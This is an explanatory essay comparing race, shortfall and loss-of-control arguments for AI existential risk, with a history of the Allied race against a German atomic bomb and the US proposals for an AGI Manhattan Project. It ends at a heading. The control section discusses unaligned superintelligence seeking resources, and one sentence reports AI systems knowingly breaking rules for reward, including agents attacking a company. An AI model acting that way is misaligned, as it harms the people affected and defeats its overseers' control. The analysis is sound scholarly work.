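# Three arguments that advanced AI is an existential risk: a lost race, too little gained, and loss of control

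## The three arguments and the terms they use

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically damages humanity's prospects. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe the statement in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper for a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

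People who call AI an existential danger can mean different things. Some mean that we must not lose the AI race, others that we must not build the technology at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes US President Donald Trump on the first view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares express the second in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, lists machine superintelligence as a real threat alongside nuclear war and bioterrorism. A third, less prominent worry is that a country could have excellent AI and gain too little from it.

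These worries lead to three arguments. The race argument is that a rival who builds effective AI first could permanently dominate everyone else. The shortfall argument is that a society may have AI and still fail to gain the advantage or benefit it needs. The control argument is that a superintelligent system could pursue its own goals and humans could not stop it. People mostly make these claims separately. Grouping them makes them easier to compare, and the grouping comes from no particular author.

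### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use, distinguished four classes of existential risk in a 2013 paper. He described all four in relation to technological maturity, his term for the point where humanity has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature.

- **Human extinction:** the species dies out before it reaches maturity.
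- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity gets there in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an example.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found that few scholars restrict the term "existential risk" to extinction, and that some extend it to the collapse of civilisation or suffering on an astronomical scale. They also take two measures from Bostrom. Scope is how many people a disaster affects, and severity is how badly it affects them. An existential risk is extreme in both, affecting all or almost all future generations and causing death or a lasting,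 drastic loss in quality of life. A disaster that is just as severe but narrower in scope, or just as wide in scope but less severe, is only a global catastrophe.

The conquest of one country is therefore not an existential risk in this sense, even if it is permanent. A danger to one state's survival is better called a "national existential threat."

### Terms from computing and from strategy

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. "Narrow" AI works only in particular domains. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues cite this survey and add that estimated dates have since moved much closer to the present, and that a few people think AGI is already here.

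**Superintelligence**, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Nobody knows how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take. If it took decades, states and societies would have time to adapt.

An **intelligence explosion** would make that step short. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose objections Vold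 and Harris review, gave three reasons the cycle might stall: further gains in intelligence might not justify the effort they take, designers might leave out any motive for self-improvement, and the resources for the next upgrade might run short.

**Effective AI structures** are the combinations of models, chips, energy, organisations and trained people through which states and companies use AI.

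A **decisive strategic advantage** is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including by overcoming their nuclear deterrents. Bostrom defines it more strongly, as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Vold and Harris use the phrase for something much weaker, namely a capacity well above the human level in some relevant domains. Two writers can therefore agree that AI will bring a "decisive strategic advantage" but disagree about what will happen. The term also does not specify a method. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, leaves open whether the advantage would come through weapons or through propaganda and superhuman persuasion.

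A **security dilemma** arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe and provoke them to respond. AI looks likely to produce a bad one. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each side may misjudge where it stands. A state that believes it is about to fall behind for good may consider a **preventive attack**, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to counter an imminent attack.

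### The race argument

1. Whoever first builds effective AI structures around sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival could get there first.
3. The rival would keep control of the system it had built.
4. The rival would use the advantage to dominate everyone else, and nobody could later undo this.

Conclusion: losing the race could mean permanent subjection to the rival.

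The argument depends mostly on premise 1, that the lead would be decisive. Amadori and colleagues set out the case for it in two steps. First, once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, and a small gap widens until nobody can close it. Second, the leader uses the same systems to develop military technology, such as missile defences good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, or cyberattacks that disable the rival's means of retaliation.

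There are good reasons to doubt both steps. Spies might carry the leader's methods abroad and make the gap short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Even brilliant new designs still have to go through procurement and production. Rendall and colleagues report these doubts but add that states that fear a disarming strike may be quick to shoot in a crisis, even if the fear is groundless. If enough governments believed premise 1, their belief could therefore cause a war even if the premise were false.

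Premise 3, that operators will keep control of their AI, is easy to overlook because people who argue about races seldom state it. Amadori and colleagues treat it as central to the view that the first builder will dominate the world. If it is false, the threat comes from an AI system that has escaped its makers, not from whoever wins the race.

### The shortfall argument

1. A society needs something from AI, such as protection against a rival or a remedy for some other danger, and going without it would do drastic and lasting harm.
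2. Capable models do not supply this by themselves. They have to work within effective AI structures.
3. A society can have the models and fail to put the rest together in time.

Conclusion: a society could possess advanced AI and still suffer the harm.

Premises 2 and 3 are plausible. They draw on the same facts about procurement and slow adoption that sceptics use against the race argument. When models are harder to turn into power, a rival's lead is worth less, and a society has more to fear from its own clumsiness in adopting them.

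Premise 1 is the difficult one. Some forecasters think AI could bring enormous benefits, such as a doubled human lifespan and cures for most diseases, and a society that missed out would lose a great deal. But a country that adopts a technology late is usually only set back by some years. For the harm to be permanent, something else has to happen during the delay. A rival might gain a decisive lead, in which case the argument rests mainly on the race argument, or there might be a catastrophe that better use of AI would have prevented.

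One version of the argument gives a stronger reason to think the loss would be permanent. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call it the "intelligence curse", after the tendency of states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. If the owners of capital can produce wealth by renting AI workers, ordinary citizens lose the leverage they had because their work was needed. Society would have advanced AI and great wealth, but most people might never benefit. Whether this injustice would be irreparable or only long-lasting depends on whether citizens could regain their leverage, which is a political question.

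### The control argument

Vold and Harris complained that people rarely laid this argument out step by step, and did so themselves in four premises and three conclusions. A shorter version follows.

1. It is possible to build an AI system with such an advantage over humans that they may be unable to control it.
2. A system's intelligence does not settle its goals, so developers could build such a system with goals that conflict with human values.
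3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the system would be likely to act against human interests.

Conclusion: it is possible to build AI that poses an existential risk to humanity.

Premise 2 comes from the thesis that intelligence and goals are logically independent, which Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Premise 3 comes from his instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips, which bears people no malice but takes over the resources they live on because it needs materials.

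As it stands, the conclusion is weak, because something can be possible but very unlikely. Vold and Harris themselves judged the risk very unlikely, though they wrote in 2021, before the current generation of AI systems. Getting from "possible" to "likely" requires the further premise that developers will probably fail at **alignment**, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. According to Amadori and colleagues, nearly all experts who expect superintelligence in the near future agree that humans could not control an unaligned one, but they disagree about whether a solution will arrive in time.

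Alignment could fail because developers specify the wrong goal, or because they reward the right behaviour without knowing why the system produces it. Many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training, and the differences may show only in situations the training did not include. Rendall and colleagues add that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

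Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts collected objections in August 2024. One is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. Another is that there are many forms of power, and superior competence may not outweigh all the others. Both objections lower the probability of an existential catastrophe, but neither comes close to showing that it is zero. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it was hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

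### From one state to all of humanity

Of the three arguments, the race argument is the one where a national threat is most easily mistaken for an existential one. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman write that states would rationally see a rival's superintelligence project as an "existential threat", meaning a threat to the state's own security and independence. That usage is legitimate, but it becomes misleading when someone treats the defeat of one country as being as alarming as human extinction.

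A defender of the race argument can close the gap by adding that the rival's rule would be worldwide, permanent and terrible. The outcome would then be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States to race, feared a similar outcome, in which superintelligence makes totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower dictators within the United States. If the danger is an unbreakable monopoly, winning the race creates it too, so an advocate of racing has to show that her own side would govern better and continue to do so.

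The shortfall argument also moves from one country's loss to humanity's, with less support. If one country fails to benefit from AI, every other country can still succeed, so the argument's scope is narrow unless the failure is general. The control argument doesn't need this step, because if a superintelligence's makers cannot contain it, there is no reason to expect the harm to stay within their country.

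### How others have grouped the dangers

Several authors have published groupings that overlap with these three arguments.

| Source | Race | Shortfall | Control | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendall and colleagues | being overtaken by a rival | absent | loss of control | war |
| Katzke and Futerman | assumed for the sake of argument | absent | loss of control | war; concentration of power at home |
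| Amadori and colleagues | "dominance doctrine" | partly, in the "replacement doctrine" | "extinction doctrine" | the rest of the replacement doctrine |
| Vold and Harris | a cause of haste and conflict | absent | the control problem | weapons and misuse |

The rows group different kinds of things. Amadori and colleagues sort experts by what they predict. Under their replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work but leave the basic economic and political order in place, so the doctrine covers optimistic forecasts as well as fears about unemployment and democracy. They admit that many experts hedge between doctrines. This is consistent, since a person can give some probability to a rival controlling a superintelligence and some to nobody controlling it, as long as she does not expect both from the same system.

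Rendall and colleagues come closest to the three arguments, but they have war in place of the shortfall argument. War matters to their question of whether the United States should race, because a race could lead to war by shortening the time for decisions in a crisis and by making each side fear a shift in the balance of power. They mention the slow adoption of AI only as a reason to doubt that change will be fast. War fits awkwardly among the three arguments because people might cause it by acting on the race argument. It is also at most an indirect existential risk. Vold and Harris note that experts consider human extinction from nuclear war unlikely, and that extinction, if it came, would more likely result from the ruined environment than from the explosions.

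Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to AGI would expose the United States to all three dangers they list, and that loss of control is the worst of them. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race favours whoever is least careful. A race also leaves less time for alignment work and makes it harder for the two leading countries to collaborate on it. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to invest in safety research, alone if necessary, and to share the results, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

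Much of this advice depends on their view that China is not clearly racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has itself loosened export rules on advanced chips. But they say only that China does not obviously behave like a racer "at any rate in public". If a state held back because of its rival's public conduct while the rival was racing in private, it could still be overtaken.

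## The race against a German atomic bomb, 1939–1945

A state can also overestimate how hard its rival is racing. In the Second World War, the United States and Britain raced for the atomic bomb against a Germany that had decided not to build one. They had good reasons to start, but it is harder to explain why they took so long to learn of Germany's decision and why they continued once they knew.

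### Fission and the letter to Roosevelt

In the winter of 1938–39, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction.

Physicists soon saw two ways to make a nuclear explosive. One was to separate uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. The other was to run a reactor, in which the common form, uranium-238, absorbs neutrons and eventually becomes plutonium. A country that builds a reactor for power is therefore doing part of the work on a plutonium bomb, and outsiders cannot easily tell which it intends.

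On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. The economist Alexander Sachs, who also worked on it, delivered it on 11 October, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Einstein's letter (1939) ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. Both facts were equally consistent with a bomb project and with ordinary research.

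Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee and gave it $6,000. The transfer was first reported in February 1940, according to the physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The British did more to change American minds. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, worked out that a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 was feasible. The British government's MAUD Committee built on their work, and a draft of its report reached the leaders of American war research in July 1941, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States launched a full industrial effort on December 6, 1941, the day before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

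### The German decision

The German army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin at the start of the war and made it the centre of a uranium project. The historian Mark Walker writes in *Eine Waffenschmiede* (2014) that Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, and his colleagues knew that reactors and isotope separation could both lead to a bomb. But Germany was winning quickly with the weapons it had, and a few dozen scientists made modest progress.

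In the winter of 1941–42, when the war in the east had slowed down, Army Ordnance reviewed the research. It concluded that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to affect the war, and it handed the project to a civilian body, the Reich Research Council. The scientists now risked being sent to the front. *Selling Uranium* (Walker, 2024) describes how they defended their work without promising a bomb, by stressing the power of atomic weapons and warning that the Americans were probably developing them. Using this version of the race argument, they persuaded Albert Speer, the armaments minister, to support their research.

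Speer's support for the German atomic project was generous only by the standards of research. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the project's wartime budget at about 10 million marks. Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which Speer started after becoming convinced in June 1942 that an atomic bomb was out of reach.

Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists tried. Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, and thinks the Germans did as much as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues argue that the Germans never understood how a bomb would work. Reed (2025), one of those colleagues, reviews Walker's latest book in *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*. He notes that by the end of 1941 British and American reports had dealt with critical mass,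 triggering and premature detonation, and he sees no equivalent understanding in Germany. Neither side thinks Germany began the industrial effort a bomb required.

Popp and colleagues used the Manhattan Project's costs and staffing to estimate whether Germany could have built an atomic bomb. They found that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, but a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if a determined project had begun by about the middle of 1940. They think even that project had only a minor chance of success. So the danger was real when the Allies started work on a bomb, but it had probably passed by the time they feared it most.

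### The American effort

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, cost about $1.2 billion, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, cost about $390 million. At Hanford, the contractor DuPont hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average workforce of 22,500, because so many left the remote site. Employment across the project peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. By August 1945, some 485,000 people, or about one American in 250, had worked on it.

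The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion in total, a little under 1% of the roughly $300 billion that the United States spent on the war (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Popp and colleagues estimate that 2 billion marks was about as large a burden on the German economy as $2 billion was on the American one. By that measure, the American effort was about 200 times the size of the German one.

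The project cost more than officials in Washington had expected. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, by Bush and the Military Policy Committee, estimated a total of about $400 million in December 1942. The low estimate made the German threat look worse than it was, since a cheaper bomb would have been easier for Germany to build.

### What the Allies knew

American fears peaked in mid-1942. In June, Arthur Compton, who directed the plutonium research in Chicago, wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and had acted on it sooner. He was also asking for faster work on his own part of the programme. In the same month, Speer was being persuaded that a bomb was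 not worth attempting.

By December, Bush and his committee thought a German bomb in 1943 highly improbable, but they allowed for a German lead of six months to a year. They admitted that enemy progress was "substantially unknown" and called their comparisons "nearly pure speculation". They knew that Germany had started work in 1939 and had taken more heavy water from a Norwegian plant after Norway fell. Heavy water is useful in a reactor, so this evidence was also ambiguous.

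Given what the Allies knew, it was reasonable to race. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, some of the world's best physicists still worked there, and Hitler was already at war with much of Europe. Holding back might have left him with the only atomic bombs in the world. Even a modest chance of that justified spending a small share of the Allied war budget on a bomb that might prove unnecessary.

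The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" had he known that the Germans would not succeed. But no spy could have told him this in August 1939, because the Germans had not yet decided whether to pursue a bomb.

The case for racing weakened in 1943. That autumn or winter, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, finally set up a group to collect intelligence on enemy atomic work. By the end of the year, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because Heisenberg was easy to track and there was no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he refused to treat the matter as closed while there were reports that Germany had enough uranium. Factories could have existed undetected, and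 Groves saw any remaining doubt as a reason to go on.

The proof came from the Alsos mission, a unit that followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany looking for scientists, documents and materials. It began with thirteen military personnel and six scientists, according to the Nuclear Museum. After the Allies took Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission's scientific head, the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit, found papers at the university there, including correspondence with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, once the Allies held the German scientists and their equipment.

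### Rotblat's departure and why others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, with the British delegation. He had joined the work because he thought an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In a passage quoted in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (2005), he says he never envisaged that the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

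Rotblat doubted from early on that Germany had the resources to build a bomb, but he stayed in case it found a shortcut, according to his remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life. His unease grew in March 1944, when he heard Groves remark at dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, as he recalls in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay. The Soviets were allies at the time, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat also became more uneasy when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. When Rotblat learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

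Rotblat was the only scientist to do so. He wrote his account forty years later, and his biographer Andrew Brown has discussed other factors that may have contributed to his decision. Rotblat says colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason for staying. They wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they debated its use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let other people decide what happened to their work.

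Security rules also kept Rotblat, the only person who had acted on the argument for stopping, from sharing it with his colleagues. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that it was full of fabrications, but the officer still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland.

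### What follows for the race argument

The Manhattan Project shows that a country can race against a rival that is not racing. The claim that Germany could build an atomic bomb first was plausible in 1940 but wrong by mid-1942, and the Allies sped up their work during that period. Christian Ruhl and Haydn Belfield argue in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* that nuclear history gives reasons to distrust claims of a race. They use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up poorly matched to a state's security environment.

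But one case cannot show how often such claims are false, and the Allies' mistake cost little by the standards of the war. Their reasoning would also justify racing to build advanced AI if a needless race cost only money. It fails if racing makes an uncontrollable system more likely, because the precaution then carries a risk comparable to the one it is meant to prevent.

The Allies' alarm about a German bomb was greatest in 1942, when they had almost no information, and faded as they got more. This is consistent with the idea that people fear losing most when they know least, but the alarm may also have faded because the war was going better and the Americans were finding out how hard a bomb was to build. Rotblat reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could hardly be ahead.

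Ignorance had a different effect in Germany. In August 1945, captured German scientists tried to remember any sign of Allied work on uranium. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) records them recalling little more than a scrap of information from 1940 and a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. The scientists had missed one of the largest industrial projects in the world, and they reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. Poor intelligence seems to leave people with what they already believed about a rival. The Allies thought highly of German physics, while the Germans doubted that anyone could build a bomb during the war.

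Intelligence about the German project deserved far more effort than it received. Alsos started with fewer than twenty people, when the Manhattan Project, which its findings might have redirected, employed many tens of thousands. The equivalent work for AI has hardly begun. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still lists how to measure an American lead as an open research question. Reassurance from the rival might not help either. Heisenberg claimed after the war that he had tried, through Bohr, to persuade Allied physicists not to build a bomb. Walker does not believe him, and Reed adds that the Allies would probably have taken such a message for disinformation and worked harder.

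As Rotblat's colleagues showed, a programme can also outlive the motive that started it, but the people in charge of this one had never had just one motive. In December 1942, when the fear of Germany was still strong, Bush and the committee considered what to do if the war seemed likely to end before a bomb was ready. They concluded that if other nations were going to build atomic power plants, especially if these could also yield an explosive, the United States had to build them too. Rotblat wanted the bomb as a deterrent, which is pointless once the enemy has no bomb to deter. Anyone who wants an advantage over rivals has no such reason to stop, since the advantage is greatest when nobody else has the weapon.

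A government that learned from the German case to discount its rivals could be badly surprised. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with the help of information from spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that Groves's security forces opened mail and listened to telephone calls but caught none of the spies. Security officers did compile a file on Rotblat, but it was false.

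Yet without the American project, the spies would have had nothing to steal. Walker (2024), in the *Introduction* to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the Manhattan Project without the fear of a German bomb, or a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima. On this view, the race against Germany helped to create the race with the Soviet Union. This can't be tested, and some state would probably have built a bomb eventually, since physicists everywhere knew about fission. The fear of Germany more plausibly affected when the first bomb was built and which country built it.

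## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress proposed a second Manhattan Project, this time to build artificial general intelligence before China could. The reasoning was much like that of 1939, when scientists feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Leopold Aschenbrenner had published the fullest defence of this reasoning five months earlier.

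### From an essay to government policy

Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* came out in June 2024. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon ever built and that the United States and its allies must get it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the series has reportedly influenced American policymakers.

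The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. The first, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to the news site MeriTalk, the Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a "DX rating", which would give it top priority for money and resources. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the Commission for calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

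The Trump administration adopted the language of a race in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in the title. The House Republican Policy Committee summarises the plan's aims as faster innovation, more American infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security.

In November 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In the Federal Register text, he describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But the Department of Energy, which leads the mission, says its purpose is to double the productivity and impact of American research. This is a plan to use AI in science rather than a crash programme to build AGI.

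In September 2026, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while resisting calls for a slowdown, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But none of these measures set up the project the Commission had asked for. Katzke and Futerman distinguish between wanting a general technological lead over China and racing to superintelligence. In December 2024, they thought most American politicians wanted only the general lead. Although the slogans go further, the policies since then mostly fit that description.

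The companies have used the argument too. Anthropic has written that responsibility for the most capable AI should rest with elected governments and not authoritarian ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has cited the race with China to oppose particular regulations, such as rules on using copyrighted material.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

1. Once AI can do AI research as well as people, superintelligence will follow quickly, in about a year according to the forum post *Summary of Situational Awareness*.
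2. Superintelligence will compress decades of military progress into a few years, so a short lead will be decisive.
3. China could catch up with the United States or overtake it.
4. If China won, it could set up a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.
5. A long American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, and a short one would not.

Conclusion: the United States should secure a long lead and then use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

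Aschenbrenner illustrates the military claim with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and at least roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers would develop weapons day and night. A lead of a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

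He does not think nuclear weapons would save the loser. Better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles in secret, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile.

Coups and popular uprisings have brought down dictators in the past. The claim about permanent dictatorship is that a dictator with superintelligence could prevent both, using an army and a police force of machines that never disobeyed, and near-perfect lie detection to find anyone who was disloyal.

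Unlike people who simply want to win, Aschenbrenner also accepts that superintelligence might escape human control. He argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or divert much of its computing power to alignment, while a two-month lead would force it to press on. Once the United States had clearly won, he would have it promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted the safety rules. He models this deal on the American offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build the bomb.

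### Would a lead of months be decisive?

The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of decades can win a war once an army has turned it into equipment and learned to use it, but not that a few months' lead in software can grow that large. Aschenbrenner relies on the intelligence explosion to widen the lead, and then on robot factories, which would have to be built first. He admits that unknown frictions could slow things down, but says that no godlike advances are necessary. His argument that a lead of mere months could be enough relies on weapons that need less manufacturing: superhuman hacking, smaller swarms of drones and new biological weapons.

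Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. If AI capability were divided into numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but be unable to dominate one at level 29. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. OpenAI also writes in a paper on international security that general-purpose technology and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than specific weapons. These long-run effects are a good reason to care who leads in AI over several decades, but a weaker reason to rush to get ahead.

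The race argument depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Katzke and Futerman argue that if progress is gradual, other countries can keep up, and a rival who sees defeat coming has time to interfere. But a sudden jump makes control harder, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an AI system gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage if they cannot control it. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore requires an intelligence explosion that is too fast for China to follow but slow enough for Americans to manage. In his plan, a two-year lead over China is meant to make both possible.

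### How long is the lead?

Estimates of the American lead measure different things. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner judged that Chinese language models were at best as good as those of the second tier of American companies. That judgement is now old, and even a current comparison of published models would leave out any better systems that companies have not released. Two countries with equally good models may also differ greatly in how many copies they can run and how well their armed forces use them.

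Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power. How many years behind this puts China depends on how fast computing power is growing. If each side's computing power grew tenfold every year, China would be one year behind, or about two years if it tripled every year.

Aschenbrenner did not expect the American advantage in hardware to last. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. Since chip manufacturing is a small part of the cost of a data centre, China could afford the difference. He thought electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire existing capacity of the United States.

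The biggest uncertainty is theft. Aschenbrenner expected that better algorithms might soon help American companies as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought that somebody could explain the essential ideas in an hour's phone call, and that China could easily infiltrate the companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a common five-level security scale, where level 5 means that a company can withstand the most determined attacks by powerful states. Spies who stole a finished model would not need the algorithms. A competitor can also narrow the gap without a break-in, by training its system on the answers of a better one.

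*Astral Codex Ten* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that is roughly right, a single serious leak could shrink the US lead far more than safety rules would. Aschenbrenner himself ranked securing the laboratories above every other measure. People who oppose safety rules to protect the US lead but tolerate weak security have the wrong priorities.

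### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, and advised Americans to assume that it would. He did not claim that China was already racing.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has examined the claim that a race is already under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his conclusion that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence about its investment and concentration of resources supports the claim. Rendall and colleagues quote his later verdict that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Some lobbyists may sincerely believe in the race, but groups with inside knowledge and something to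 gain have exaggerated foreign threats before.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to several signs that no race to AGI is under way. Governments invest relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still move between countries, and many companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers needed to run them. A government that thought AGI would decide its survival would be unlikely to allow this.

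The evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is weaker. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The signs of restraint also have other explanations. A company that is behind may publish its models to win users from the leader, and a government may let it do so until the models become dangerous. China could also be racing in secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, which German scientists never noticed. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be harder to hide, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe. But from above, a data centre used to train a superintelligence looks much the same as one used to run a chatbot.

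On balance, the evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh on what China has done so far, but it is a weaker guide to what China would do if it came to share Aschenbrenner's beliefs. American policy could affect that. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner's story makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. He draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who thought governments failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they put national defence ahead of humanity's safety. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that the two countries are in a race.

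### The Manhattan trap

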